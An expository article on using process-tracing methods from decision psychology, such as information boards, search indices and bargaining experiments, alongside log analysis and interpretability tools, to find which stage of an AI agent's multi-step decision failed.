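# Process tracing for AI agents: finding the stage at which a multi-step decision fails

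## The stages of a decision and three ways to observe them

Process tracing is a family of methods from behavioural decision research, the branch of psychology that studies how people judge and choose. Researchers record what a person looks up before deciding, in what order, and when the person stops looking, and they infer from that record how the person decided. More recently, they have applied the same methods to AI agents. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, such as a search engine or an order form, and reading the results. When an agent decides badly, whoever repairs it needs to know which part of the decision went wrong.

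Suppose a manufacturer tells an agent to buy 500 valves from the cheapest supplier that can deliver by 1 March and holds a current safety certificate. Three firms have made offers, and the agent can open a quotation, a delivery schedule and an audit report for each. Alder is the cheapest, but its certificate has lapsed, which is recorded on page four of its audit report. Birch costs a little more and meets every condition, but the agent orders from Alder.

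Several different faults could have produced that order. The agent may have misread the task and considered only price. It may have understood the task but never opened Alder's audit report, or opened the report, noticed the lapse and decided that a small saving outweighed it. It may have weighed everything correctly and preferred Birch, but then named Alder anyway. Or it may have named Birch but typed Alder's supplier number into the order form. Each fault needs a different repair, although the manufacturer receives the same valves in every case.

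### Six stages

Each of these faults occurs at a different stage of the decision. In *framing* the task, the agent decides what would count as a good answer. *Searching* includes both what it opens and when it stops. In *integrating*, it combines what it has found into a view of each option, and in *choosing* it settles on one. In *executing*, it turns the choice into an action, here a completed form. In *monitoring*, the sixth stage, it checks the result. A failure to check does not cause the bad order but leaves it in place. The order system sends back a confirmation with Alder's name on it, and an agent that compared the confirmation with its own conclusion could still cancel the order.

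A stage-level failure is a fault in one of these stages, whether or not it spoils the final outcome. Evidence of such a failure usually has to come from the trajectory, which is the full sequence of the agent's observations, written reasoning, actions and results in one run.

The scheme borrows from older divisions of human decision making. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, organised their review of the field around acquiring information, evaluating it and acting on it, and learning from feedback, and they stressed that much depends on how a person initially represents the task. Rangel, Camerer and Montague (2008), in *A framework for studying the neurobiology of value-based decision making*, also put representing the problem first. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, a laboratory study of choices between juices, separates choosing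 from executing. It distinguishes comparing the values of two offers from turning the result into an eye movement, and a bias could in principle enter at either point or at several others.

Real decisions do not pass through the six stages in order. What an agent finds may change its understanding of the task, which in turn determines what it looks for. Experiments on people show how closely framing and searching are linked. In a method called active information search, participants get only a bare description of a risky situation and must ask for anything else they want to know. *The role of process data* (Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard, 2011) reports that participants often ask how they could control the outcome and do not ask for probabilities at all. An experimenter who gives them a finished table of probabilities and payoffs has already done part of the deciding for them,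 and would never see this.

A further complication with agents is that the model is only part of the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into the language model and a harness, the code that builds the model's prompts, calls its tools and runs the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. If the manufacturer's harness cuts every document off after three pages, the lapsed certificate on page four never reaches the model, even though the agent opened the report. The search stage has failed, and changing the model would not fix it.

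Faults also differ in how far they spread. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues separate surface-level failures, where the model produces a single wrong output, from trajectory-level failures, which develop over the run. A mistyped supplier number is an example of a surface-level failure. Misreading the task is a trajectory-level failure, and is more troublesome because every later step can be sensible given the misreading.

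### What the outcome leaves open

If each of six stages can be sound or faulty, there are 64 possible combinations, but a grade of right or wrong separates them into only two groups. Decision researchers faced this problem long before there were AI agents. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues point out that a single choice between two gambles may fit expected utility theory, prospect theory (in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point) and several simple rules of thumb. They also cite work by Andreas Glöckner and Ann-Katrin Herbold, who found that prospect theory predicted choices well but had to reject its assumptions about how people make them.

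Outcomes are more informative when the experimenter designs the task around the question. The manufacturer could move the note about the certificate from the audit report to the quotation, which the agent always opens. If the agent then orders from Birch, the problem was probably in the search. This works only if the rival explanations predict different choices, and the experimenter has to think of those explanations beforehand. If they predict the same choice, more outcomes of the same kind will not help. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, consider process data most valuable in this situation.

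A good outcome can also hide a fault. Suppose that next month all three certificates are valid. The agent again ignores the audit reports and picks the cheapest firm, and this time it is right. A test that scores only the order would give full marks to a search that will fail when another certificate lapses. The organisers of the NeurIPS workshop *Interpreting Agent Behavior (IAB)* make a similar complaint about current benchmarks, which show whether an agent succeeded but not what it did or how. Methods for explaining failures often miss such faults too, because they start from runs that failed. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) criticises these methods for being limited to cases with an explicit error and proposes asking what led an agent to any given action, successful or not.

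Whoever marks an answer as wrong also relies on a framing of the task, and Einhorn and Hogarth warned that the marker's framing may be the worse of the two. Their example was the car maker Chrysler, which had just reported large losses. A forecaster who thinks the losses came from a stable process should predict a recovery towards the average, while one who sees them as a sign of failing management should predict still larger losses. Nobody can call either forecast an error until they know which account of the firm is correct. Einhorn and Hogarth added that even when a person's answer agrees with the supposedly optimal one, both may rest on the same misreading of the situation. So anyone who concludes that an agent framed its task wrongly needs independent grounds for saying what the task was.

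### Lookups, logs and activations

Three families of methods are meant to show more than a decision's outcome, and the simplest way to distinguish them is by what each records.

Process tracing records the information a decision maker looks up. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues define its data as "time-dependent, predecisional observations", meaning observations made before the choice and tied to a point in time. The classic set-up uses an information board, a table of options and attributes whose cells stay hidden until the participant opens them. The researcher records which cells the participant opens, in what order and for how long, and can try to infer a decision strategy, a rule for turning information into a choice, from these patterns. An agent leaves a comparable record whenever it must call a tool to see a document. If the harness pastes all nine supplier documents into the prompt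 at the start, there are no lookups to record and the method cannot be used.

The 2017 review defines process tracing more broadly, also including spoken thoughts, pupil size, skin conductance and brain scans. Two of these have rough equivalents for agents in the other two families, with written reasoning standing in for spoken thoughts and activations for brain scans. Lookups are worth keeping separate because they are behaviour, so we can establish that an agent never opened the audit report without trusting its account of itself. But opening a document doesn't prove that the agent used it. Even with people, researchers are still examining the assumption that a resting gaze means the mind is processing what the eye sees. Measurement can also disturb the process being measured, which the review calls distortion risk. For example, a person may search a table of closed cells differently from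 how they would search an open page.

Political scientists use the term process tracing for a different method. Bennett and Checkel (2012), in *Process Tracing*, trace the term to American cognitive psychology of the late 1960s or early 1970s and credit the political scientist Alexander George with borrowing it in 1979. In political science, it means using evidence from inside a historical case, such as archives and interview transcripts, to test an explanation of how that case came about. A stock example is working out whether a row of fifty dominoes fell because the first one toppled the rest or because somebody bumped the table. Psychologists instead typically give many people the same task under controlled conditions and compare what they look up.

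The second family, trace analysis, records the whole written log, which a person or another language model acting as judge reads to find the error. *Explainability in Traditional and Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes this work as building explanations after the fact from execution logs, and explicitly distinguishes it from the study of a model's internals. One common form is failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as finding the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the system to fail, though definitions of that decisive step differ.

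A log holds more than a list of lookups. The manufacturer could find the sentence in which the agent dismissed the certificate as a detail, or the wrong number in the order form. But the model wrote the reasoning in the log, and may have left out whatever tipped the decision. Reading one failed run after the event is also closer to the political scientist's method than to the psychologist's, and it runs into what Dowding, in *Process Tracing*, calls the honest detective's problem. Once the police have a prime suspect, they efficiently collect the evidence that would convict that suspect and become less likely to find evidence against anyone else. Similarly, someone who opens the log convinced that the agent searched too little will probably find a document it didn't open.

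Mechanistic interpretability goes inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, describe the field as explaining behaviour through weights, activations and the causal relations among them. Four of its tools matter most for agents:

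- A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from the activations, for instance whether Alder's certificate is valid.
- A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses the activations as a small number of active features, in the hope that a person can say what each one stands for.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations in order to change what the model does.
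- Activation patching restores or swaps the activations at one place in the model, to test whether that place causes a given output.

These tools could in principle reveal a fault that the log doesn't show, such as when an agent registers the lapse while reading but doesn't use that information. They require access to the model's internals, which outsiders seldom have for commercial systems. Zheng and colleagues could question models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they trained probes only on smaller models with open weights.

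Each kind of record has gaps, so researchers who study human decisions and those who study machine decisions both recommend combining them. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues argued in 2011 for combining methods because one can make up for weaknesses in another. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) calls for convergent evidence from several channels when interpreting groups of agents.

### Recording, correlating and causing

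With any of these methods, it is easy to claim more than the data support. Suppose the manufacturer repeats the purchase with 100 different sets of offers, each containing a cheap supplier whose certificate has lapsed. In 40 of the runs, the agent doesn't open that supplier's audit report, which is an observation about the search stage. Of those 40 runs, 30 end in a bad order, compared with 6 of the 60 runs in which the agent opened the report. Skipping the report is clearly associated with failure, but this association alone doesn't establish that the search caused the bad orders.

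They could be wrong. An agent that has misread the task as a search for the lowest price has no reason to open an audit report, and would disregard the lapsed certificate if it did, so a single framing error could produce both the unopened report and the bad order. To find out, the manufacturer has to intervene by giving the agent the text of the report in those 40 runs and changing nothing else. If the bad orders drop from 30 to about 4, which would match the rate in the other runs, the missing report was the cause. If they stay near 30, the cause is something else, quite possibly the framing.

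In that last case, the unopened report would still be useful evidence. Bennett and Checkel compare such evidence to the dye that doctors inject before a heart scan, which shows the damage without causing it.

A probe can show that a model's activations contain information without explaining the model's answer. Zheng and colleagues asked language models to read the transcript of a failed run and name the step that had caused the failure. On the shorter transcripts, which averaged nine steps, one mid-sized model named the right step at best 14% of the time, while a probe on its activations identified it 48% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which had labelled examples to learn from while the prompted model had none. Probing the activations did not change the model's answers. A separate intervention raised accuracy to 30% by taking the step that certain internal components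 attended to most and feeding it into the components that produce the answer.

Even a successful intervention may not explain how an agent reaches a decision. Aghzal and colleagues studied a web agent that tried to use buttons and search boxes that were not on the page. They could predict the mistake from the activations before the agent wrote anything, and could usually prevent it by steering, yet they concluded that they had not explained how the agent arrives at the decision. One practical answer is to judge an explanation by the predictions it supports. Researchers at Anthropic take this approach, reasoning that if misleading parameter names caused a coding error, renaming the parameters should make the error go away. Such tests are harder to run on agents than on single answers, because a change at step three alters what the agent sees at every later step, and the edited run soon has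 little in common with the original.

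## Hidden tables: inferring a strategy from what people look up

The psychologist John Payne introduced the information board to decision research in 1976. In his version, participants told the experimenter which cell of a physical grid they wanted to see, and the experimenter noted the request, revealed the contents and covered them again. Other studies of the period kept the information on cards in envelopes.

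Researchers wanted such a record because choices alone had not settled how people decide. In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986) noted that almost all earlier work on time pressure had compared only the information people received with the choices they made. They agreed with Peter Wright, whose work was the best known, that such comparisons generally cannot show that a person has switched strategies.

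Their own experiments used Mouselab, a program they had written with David Schkade for the IBM personal computer. It replaces the board with closed boxes on a screen. A box opens when the participant moves the cursor into it and closes when the cursor leaves, and the program logs the order and duration of every opening. The team calculated that people could move the cursor between boxes in under a tenth of a second, so the pace of the search should depend mainly on how long they take to decide where to point.

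Researchers still use a web version. According to MouselabWEB's *Monitoring information acquisition processes on the Web*, the technique has been applied to financial analysts and submarine commanders as well as ordinary consumers. In a recent example, *Political affiliation impacts climate attention and choice beyond extreme weather exposure*, the experimenters compared how long each participant kept boxes about carbon and boxes about a bonus open.

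### Five strategies on one table

Suppose a buyer at the valve manufacturer does the agent's job by hand. Only Alder and Birch are left, both certificates are valid, and someone has scored the two firms out of ten on four attributes. The buyer knows how much each attribute matters (the weights in the top row) but has to open the eight scores one at a time.

| | Price | Delivery | Safety record | Warranty |
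|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Alder | 9 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Birch | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

*Weighted adding* multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, which gives Alder 49 and Birch 44. Researchers often treat it as the standard for a good decision because it uses every score and weight. *Equal weights* adds the raw scores, so Birch wins by 23 to 19.

*Satisficing*, which Herbert Simon described in 1955, means choosing the first option that is good enough on every attribute. A buyer who requires at least 4 on every attribute and starts with Alder stops reading that row at the delivery score of 3. The buyer then reads Birch's row, finds nothing below 4 and orders. If Birch had come first, the buyer would never have looked at Alder.

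The *lexicographic* rule picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and moves to the next attribute only to break a tie. Here the choice depends only on the two prices. *Elimination by aspects*, which Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, also starts with the most important attribute, but it discards options that fall below a minimum on that attribute, then repeats this with the next attribute until one option remains. With a minimum of 4, both firms pass on price, and Alder is eliminated on delivery.

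| Strategy | Cells opened | Spread of the search | Order | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted adding | 8 | even | by option | Alder |
| Equal weights | 8 | even | by option | Birch |
| Satisficing | 6 | uneven across options | by option | Birch |
| Lexicographic | 2 | uneven across attributes | by attribute | Alder |
| Elimination by aspects | 4 | uneven across attributes | by attribute | Birch |

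A manager who saw only the purchase order could not tell weighted adding from the lexicographic rule, since both lead to Alder. The difference matters because the lexicographic buyer would have ordered from Alder even if its delivery score had been zero. Researchers call weighted adding a compensatory strategy because a good score on one attribute can make up for a bad score on another. The lexicographic rule does not allow this. The buyer's search shows which strategy was used, since the lexicographic buyer opens two cells and the buyer who uses weighted adding opens eight.

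### Measuring a search

Real searches are messier than those in the table, so researchers summarise them in numbers. Payne and colleagues used eight measures. The simplest are the number of openings, counting repeats, and the average viewing time per opening. They measured how evenly people search by taking the variance of the shares of viewing time that the options received, and did the same for attributes. The variance across options is zero if a buyer spends the same time on both firms. If the satisficing buyer spends equal time on all six cells, Alder receives a third of the viewing time and Birch two thirds, so the variance is about 0.03.

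The direction of search needs a count of moves from one cell to the next. A move is option-wise if it stays with the same supplier and changes the attribute, and attribute-wise if it stays with the same attribute and changes the supplier. Payne's 1976 search index compares the two counts:

search index = (option-wise moves − attribute-wise moves) ÷ (option-wise moves + attribute-wise moves)

The index runs from −1, when every counted move is attribute-wise, to +1, when every counted move is option-wise. It excludes diagonal moves, which change both supplier and attribute, and immediate reopenings of the same cell.

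Now take a buyer who clicks around the table with no plan. The numbers below give the order of the buyer's nine openings.

| | Price | Delivery | Safety record | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Birch | 6, 9 | 3 | 8 | 5 |

Nine openings make eight moves. Three are option-wise (from opening 1 to 2, 5 to 6 and 8 to 9), one is attribute-wise (3 to 4) and the other four are diagonal. The search index is therefore (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5, which looks like a clear preference for studying one supplier at a time.

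The preference comes from the shape of the table. From any cell, three other cells belong to the same supplier and only one belongs to the same attribute, so random clicking produces about three option-wise moves for every attribute-wise one. Pachur, Hertwig and colleagues (2013) used tables of this shape in *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice* and calculated that a random searcher would make 42.9% of moves within an option and 14.3% within an attribute. These percentages also give an index of 0.5. With four suppliers and two attributes, random clicking would give about −0.5. It would average zero only on a square table.

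Ulf Böckenholt and Linda Hynan examined this problem in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy* (1994) and derived an alternative that takes random search as its baseline. For a table with *m* options and *k* attributes and a search of *N* moves, it is:

corrected index = √N × [(m × k ÷ N) × (option-wise − attribute-wise moves) − (k − m)] ÷ √[m²(k − 1) + k²(m − 1)]

The formula compares the observed lead of option-wise moves over attribute-wise moves with the lead expected from random clicking. If each click is equally likely to land on any of the *m × k* cells, the next move is option-wise with probability (*k* − 1) ÷ *mk* and attribute-wise with probability (*m* − 1) ÷ *mk*. On the buyer's table these probabilities are 3/8 and 1/8, so the expected lead is 1/4 per move, or 2 after eight moves. The buyer's actual lead was also 2 (3 − 1). The corrected index is the actual lead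 minus the expected lead, divided by the standard deviation of the lead under random clicking, which is about 1.87 here. Since the two leads are equal, the buyer's index is zero.

If a buyer made the same numbers of each kind of move on a table with four suppliers and two attributes, Payne's index would still be 0.5. But random clicking on that table should produce 2 more attribute-wise moves than option-wise ones, and the buyer made 2 more option-wise moves. The difference from chance is therefore 4, and the corrected index is 4 ÷ 1.87 = 2.14. This is fairly good evidence of option-wise search, although the same lead on the wide table was not.

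The corrected index has problems too. Riedl and Brandstätter (2006), in *Measures for Quantitative Process-Tracing Methods*, report that Payne and Bettman responded in 1994 by pointing out its weaknesses on square tables. As a pragmatic solution, Riedl and Brandstätter suggest using Payne's index for square tables and the corrected index for the rest. They also warn that the range of the corrected index depends on the size of the table and the number of moves. If a person searches for twice as long in exactly the same way, the index grows by a factor of √2.

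This matters for studies of time pressure, because a hurried search is shorter and its corrected index will be closer to zero even if the person's habits have not changed. A change of sign is harder to explain by a shorter search alone. In the eye-tracking study *Time pressure effects on decision-making in intertemporal loss scenarios*, the average index fell from 0.29 without time pressure to below zero with it, which suggests a real shift towards comparing options attribute by attribute.

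Both indices also depend on which supplier the buyer views first in each comparison, which has little to do with strategy. A buyer might compare Alder and Birch on price, then on delivery, then on the remaining attributes. If the buyer returns to Alder's row after each comparison, the moves between columns are diagonal and Payne's index is −1. If the buyer starts each new comparison with the supplier just viewed, those moves count as option-wise and the index is only −0.14. The corrected index goes from −3.29 to −1.57, even though the buyer makes the same four comparisons in both cases.

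### Searching against the clock

To study what determines which of several available strategies people use, Payne and colleagues first simulated ten strategies on thousands of random decision problems. They measured effort by counting elementary operations, such as reading a value, comparing two values or adding them. They measured accuracy on a scale where random choice scores 0 and weighted adding with unlimited time scores 1.

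Shortcuts often did well, but the best one depended on the problem. The figures here are for problems that could include dominated options, which are options that another one matches or beats on every attribute. Equal weights scored 0.89 when the attributes had similar weights and 0.67 when the weights were very uneven, while the lexicographic rule rose from 0.69 to 0.90. Weighted adding needed about 160 operations on average, equal weights 85 and the lexicographic rule 60.

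The researchers then capped every strategy at 50 operations to simulate severe time pressure. The accuracy of weighted adding fell to 0.28 because it ran out of operations after examining only a few options. Elimination by aspects still scored 0.65 when the weights were uneven. So someone who adapts well should search more by attribute when one attribute matters far more than the rest, and also when time is very short.

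To find out whether people do this, the team gave 16 Duke University students 20 sets of four gambles. The gambles in a set had the same four possible outcomes with the same probabilities but differed in what each outcome paid, so the probabilities served as weights. The probabilities were fairly similar in half of the sets and varied widely in the other half. Each student saw every set twice, once without a time limit and once with a 15-second limit, shown by a clock on the screen that slowly disappeared. In pilot studies, people without a limit had taken about 50 seconds. The students could win up to $9.99 on a gamble they had chosen. A further experiment with ten students raised the limit to 25 seconds.

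| | No limit | 15 seconds | No limit | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 16 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| Openings per decision | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Seconds per opening | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 37% | 40% | 31% | 33% |
| Payne's search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | about 0 | about 0 |

With 25 seconds, the students looked at each box more briefly and perhaps concentrated a little more on the most likely outcome, but the direction of their search did not change. With 15 seconds, their search shifted slightly towards attributes. Payne and colleagues suggested that people respond to time pressure first by working faster, then by leaving out less important information, and only then by changing strategy.

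The evidence for that last step is weak. The index moved by only 0.06, with a p-value just under 0.06, and the tests treated hundreds of decisions as separate data points although they came from 16 people. The proposed order also rests on a comparison between two small groups of different students.

Uneven probabilities had a much larger effect, moving the index from −0.12 to −0.37 in the 15-second experiment and from 0.12 to −0.13 in the 25-second one. Saving effort cannot easily explain this, because in the simulation uneven probabilities changed each strategy's accuracy but left the number of operations about the same. The students seem to have noticed which kind of problem they faced and searched accordingly. The shape of the table cannot explain the result either, since both kinds of problem used identical tables and any bias in the index applies equally to both.

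The students also learned during the 15-second experiment. In the first half, time pressure cut their accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, they scored 0.63 under pressure and 0.61 without it.

*The Adaptive Decision Maker* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1993) developed this into a general account of how people balance effort against accuracy. In later experiments, reported in *When time is money*, delay reduced what participants could earn. They generally adapted, but sometimes failed to when features of the problem called for conflicting adjustments. Under this kind of pressure, participants told to aim for accuracy earned a lower expected payoff than those told to save effort.

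### What a search record leaves open

Many strategies produce the same search, so a search doesn't always identify the strategy behind it. Riedl and Brandstätter compared 14 strategies from the literature and found five that require a person to open every cell of one option before moving to the next. Any of the five would produce six option-wise moves on the buyer's table and one move between suppliers. They include weighted adding, equal weights, and a rule that takes the option with the most even scores.

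Researchers can often separate such strategies by combining the search with the final choice. Barring a slip in the arithmetic, a buyer who opens all eight cells and orders from Alder is not using equal weights, and one who orders from Birch is not using weighted adding. This works only because the two rules lead to different choices with these scores. A full search ending in Birch would still fit the rule about even scores, and researchers would need another table to exclude that rule.

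Another approach is to record what people look at while they follow a known strategy. Pachur and colleagues cite work by Su and colleagues, who compared the eye movements of people following a weighting-and-adding procedure with those of people choosing freely and found that they differed strongly. A recorded pattern is better evidence of what a strategy looks like than a prediction worked out on paper, because it includes the rereading and wandering that people do even when they follow a rule.

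The order of a search can help predict how good the decision will be, even when it does not identify a strategy. Cao studied 220 people who sampled from options before choosing (*The Influence of Search Behavior on Perception and Decision-Making*, 2025). Models that included the order of sampling predicted decision quality better than models that used only unordered measures, and they did much worse once Cao removed the order.

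Researchers have also measured how much closed boxes distort a search. They gave people apartment choices and gambles, some in Mouselab and some under an eye tracker with all the information visible. Ten process measures differed between the two methods, and so did the participants' choices. In Mouselab, getting information took longer and people searched more systematically. This distortion affects comparisons less when both conditions use Mouselab, though slow access could still affect one condition more than the other. The distortion also matters less for AI agents, which often have to request documents one at a time in ordinary use.

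The arrangement of the boxes may also matter. Pachur and colleagues found much less option-wise search than several earlier studies of similar gambles. They noted that some of those studies had drawn a line between the two gambles or grouped each payoff with its probability, and raised the possibility that this encouraged people to read one gamble at a time. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* avoids this problem with a task that scatters 16 closed boxes over the screen in random order. The task also records how participants organise what they have found, on the same scale as Payne's index, which provides some evidence about what happens after a box opens.

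Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch objected in 2008 that people can weigh and combine many pieces of information quickly and automatically, without doing the sums step by step. When they showed participants all the information at once, many very quickly made the choices that weighted adding would produce. On this view, the simple strategies that people use under time pressure in Mouselab may reflect the slowness of getting information from the boxes more than the limits of human thinking. If people combine information automatically, a search record would also show almost nothing except that they had read the table.

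No index can resolve that objection, but the record of what people looked up can still rule strategies out. Somebody who never opened a delivery score cannot have weighed it, however fast the mind works, and a strategy that depends on comparing two prices is doubtful if people rarely look at one price right after the other.

### The priority heuristic

A dispute over one particular strategy put this power to rule things out to the test. In 2006 Eduard Brandstätter, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed the priority heuristic, a relative of the lexicographic rule meant to describe how people choose between gambles. For two gambles that each pay either a larger or a smaller gain, it works as follows:

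1. Compare the minimum gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, take the gamble with the higher minimum.
2. Otherwise, compare the probabilities of the minimum gains. If they differ by at least ten percentage points, take the gamble whose minimum is less likely.
3. Otherwise, take the gamble with the higher maximum gain.

Suppose someone must choose between a 45% chance of €6,000 and a 90% chance of €3,000, and otherwise gets nothing. Both minimums are zero, so the first step doesn't settle the choice. The probabilities of getting nothing are 55% and 10%, so the second step leads to the €3,000 gamble. Now reduce the chances of winning to 0.1% and 0.2%. The probabilities of getting nothing become 99.9% and 99.8%, which are too close to settle the choice, and the third step leads to the €6,000 gamble. Expected utility theory does not allow this reversal, because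 both chances of winning have shrunk by the same factor, but people often make it.

Across 260 problems, the heuristic predicted the majority choice better than ten other heuristics and three expectation models, including a version of prospect theory. Expectation models assume that people weight each payoff by its probability and add up the results, much as in weighted adding. If the heuristic also describes how people choose, they should compare the gambles one feature at a time and stop as soon as a comparison decides the choice.

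Eric Johnson, Michael Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Martijn Willemsen checked this with Mouselab in 2008. According to a summary of their results by Pachur and colleagues, 11 of 28 tests matched the heuristic's predictions, three were significant in the opposite direction and 14 showed no significant difference. Johnson and his co-authors concluded that the heuristic fails to predict major features of how people acquire information.

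Pachur and colleagues, who include all three of the heuristic's inventors, replied that every precise model will deviate from the data and that a fair test should compare how far rival models deviate. They also objected that one of the 2008 predictions did not follow from the heuristic. For their own test, they gave 40 students in Berlin a Mouselab task with 24 pairs of gambles and derived numerical predictions for both kinds of model. For each prediction, they assumed that people read every box once, one gamble at a time, before they begin to decide.

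The direction of search fit the heuristic slightly better than the expectation model. The heuristic predicted that between 25% and 33% of moves would compare the two gambles on the same feature, depending on how many steps the problem needed, whereas the expectation model predicted 14% for every problem. The students made between 23% and 26% of their moves this way. Over all types of move, the average error was 5.4 percentage points for the heuristic and 6.2 for the expectation model, which did no better than assuming random search. The heuristic's advantage depends on the assumed first reading. When the researchers assumed that people read from left to right, both models did worse.

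Under the heuristic, the number of openings should have risen with the number of steps a problem required, but it fell slightly, from 13.2 for one-step problems to 11.9 for three-step ones. The team also ran ten tests of which boxes people opened most. Three supported the heuristic, two supported the expectation model and five supported neither. The two that supported the expectation model are weak evidence for it, because random search would also spread the openings evenly.

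The students kept returning to the largest payoffs, which neither model had predicted. Researchers usually take frequent opening as a sign that the information matters to the decision, so Pachur and colleagues tested rules that put the largest payoff first. None predicted choices better than chance. Instead, people looked more often at payoffs that differed a lot between the two gambles. This may be because two payoffs of around 800 are easy to remember as one number, while 800 and 1,200 have to be remembered separately and may need a second look. Treating the most-opened box as the deciding factor could therefore be badly wrong.

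In a second experiment, 40 students in Basel chose between two gambles in each of 48 problems on which the heuristic and prospect theory predicted opposite choices. When the two gambles had similar expected values, the heuristic predicted 62% of choices correctly and prospect theory 38%. When one gamble was worth five or six times as much as the other, the heuristic predicted 25% correctly and prospect theory 75%. Pachur and colleagues concluded that people use different strategies for hard and easy problems.

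The search records support that conclusion only weakly. Comparisons on the same feature made up 22% of moves in the hard problems and 19% in the easy ones, and the students opened the boxes in much the same proportions in both. If they did change strategy, they mostly changed how they combined the information after gathering it.

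## Hidden payoffs in bargaining and planning: locating errors across several steps

A buyer who compares two suppliers makes one decision from one table, but in many problems the best first step depends on what will happen several steps later. The standard method for these problems is backward induction, which means working out what would happen at the last step, using that to decide the step before it, and continuing back to the start.

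People often don't follow backward induction. In bargaining experiments, they made generous offers and rejected small ones that would have earned them money. In the early 1990s, economists disagreed about whether people did this because they cared about fairness or because they had difficulty thinking ahead. Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer, Sankar Sen and Talia Rymon used Mouselab to find out, first in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993) and then in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (2002).

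### Three rounds of bargaining

Two players divide a sum of money, called the pie. In round 1 the pie is about $5.00, and the first player offers the second a share. If the second player refuses, the pie shrinks to about $2.50 and the second player makes the offer. If the first player refuses, the pie shrinks to about $1.25 and the first player makes a final offer. If the second player refuses again, both get nothing.

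Suppose both players care only about money, and each knows this about the other. The game can then be solved from the end:

1. In round 3, the second player will accept almost anything, so the first player can keep nearly all of the $1.25.
2. In round 2, the first player will therefore refuse anything below $1.25. The second player has to offer $1.25 and keeps the other $1.25.
3. In round 1, the second player will therefore refuse anything below $1.25. The first player offers $1.25 and keeps $3.75.

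Economists call this solution the subgame-perfect equilibrium, because each player's plan is the best reply to the other's at every point the game could reach. The opening offer equals the second pie minus the third. Crawford (2006) points out in *Look-ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* that the first pie does not affect this offer, provided that pie is large enough.

Other ways of thinking lead to other offers and need other information:

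| First player | Pies needed | Opening offer |
|---|---|---|
| Always offers half | first | $2.50 |
| Self-interested, treats round 2 as the last | second | $2.50 |
| Self-interested, looks ahead to round 3 | second and third | $1.25 |

The self-interested player who treats round 2 as the last expects the opponent to keep the whole $2.50 then, and so has to offer that amount now. Because $2.50 is half of the first pie, a fair player would make the same offer. Changing the second pie to $3.50 would separate the two explanations, since the fair player would still offer $2.50 and the short-sighted one would offer $3.50. Crawford (2015), in *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, accepts that well-designed games can in principle reveal people's thinking from their decisions alone. But in the games that interest economists, such designs are often barely feasible, whereas recording lookups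 adds little cost.

### Which pies the players opened

Participants played a series of these games with different anonymous partners. Each pie was in a closed box that players could open for free. The experimenters did not allow notes, and they varied the pies slightly from game to game so that players could not rely on memory.

The offers were far from the equilibrium, as in earlier studies without closed boxes. Crawford takes this as a sign that the boxes did not change people's decisions much. Mouselab did alter choices in the eye-tracking comparison, but searching three boxes takes far less work than searching a full table.

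Crawford reports that 19% of the players never opened the second pie and 10% never opened the third. Players spent 60–75% of their looking time on the first pie, the only one that does not affect the equilibrium offer. They spent 20–30% on the second and 5–10% on the third, and they mostly moved forward through the rounds.

Players who looked at the later pies more often, or moved backward more often, tended to make and accept offers closer to the equilibrium, although the relationship was weak. Johnson and colleagues also found evidence of three groups of players. Some treated the first round as the whole game, some looked one round ahead, and some looked two. The fewer rounds players looked ahead, the further their searches and decisions were from the equilibrium.

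### Computer opponents and training

These results do not show why players neglected the later rounds. Players may have wanted an even split, which would give them no use for the second and third pies, or they may never have thought of working backward. To separate these explanations, the experimenters told a new set of players that they would face a computer programmed to act as a rational, self-interested player. After four games, they taught the same players backward induction, without telling them how to search the boxes, and had them continue against the computer.

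| Opponent | Search | Offers and acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | mostly the first pie, moving forward | far from equilibrium |
| Computer | only slightly different | closer, but still far |
| Computer, after training | close to the backward pattern | approximately at equilibrium |

Few people feel they owe a computer a fair share, and this computer would not reject an offer out of spite. If fairness had been the only cause of the high offers, they should have dropped to the equilibrium as soon as players faced the computer. They dropped only part of the way, so the players' reasoning was also partly at fault. Training closed most of the remaining gap, which suggests that the players could do the arithmetic, a single subtraction, but had not known the method.

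Crawford attributes roughly half of the deviations to revenge motives, including fear of a partner's revenge, and half to cognitive limits. The split cannot be precise because playing against a computer known to be rational removed both fairness concerns and doubt about whether the partner understood backward induction. With a human partner, that doubt may lead even a player who understands backward induction to make a generous offer.

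The lookups help to separate a failure to look ahead from a failure to compute. A player who never opened the later pies lacked the numbers needed for the calculation. One who opened all three and still offered the computer $2.50 had those numbers but did not combine them correctly. The two faults are linked, though, because a player who doesn't know how to use the third pie has little reason to open it. The training supports this explanation, since it taught only the method and the players' searches changed as well.

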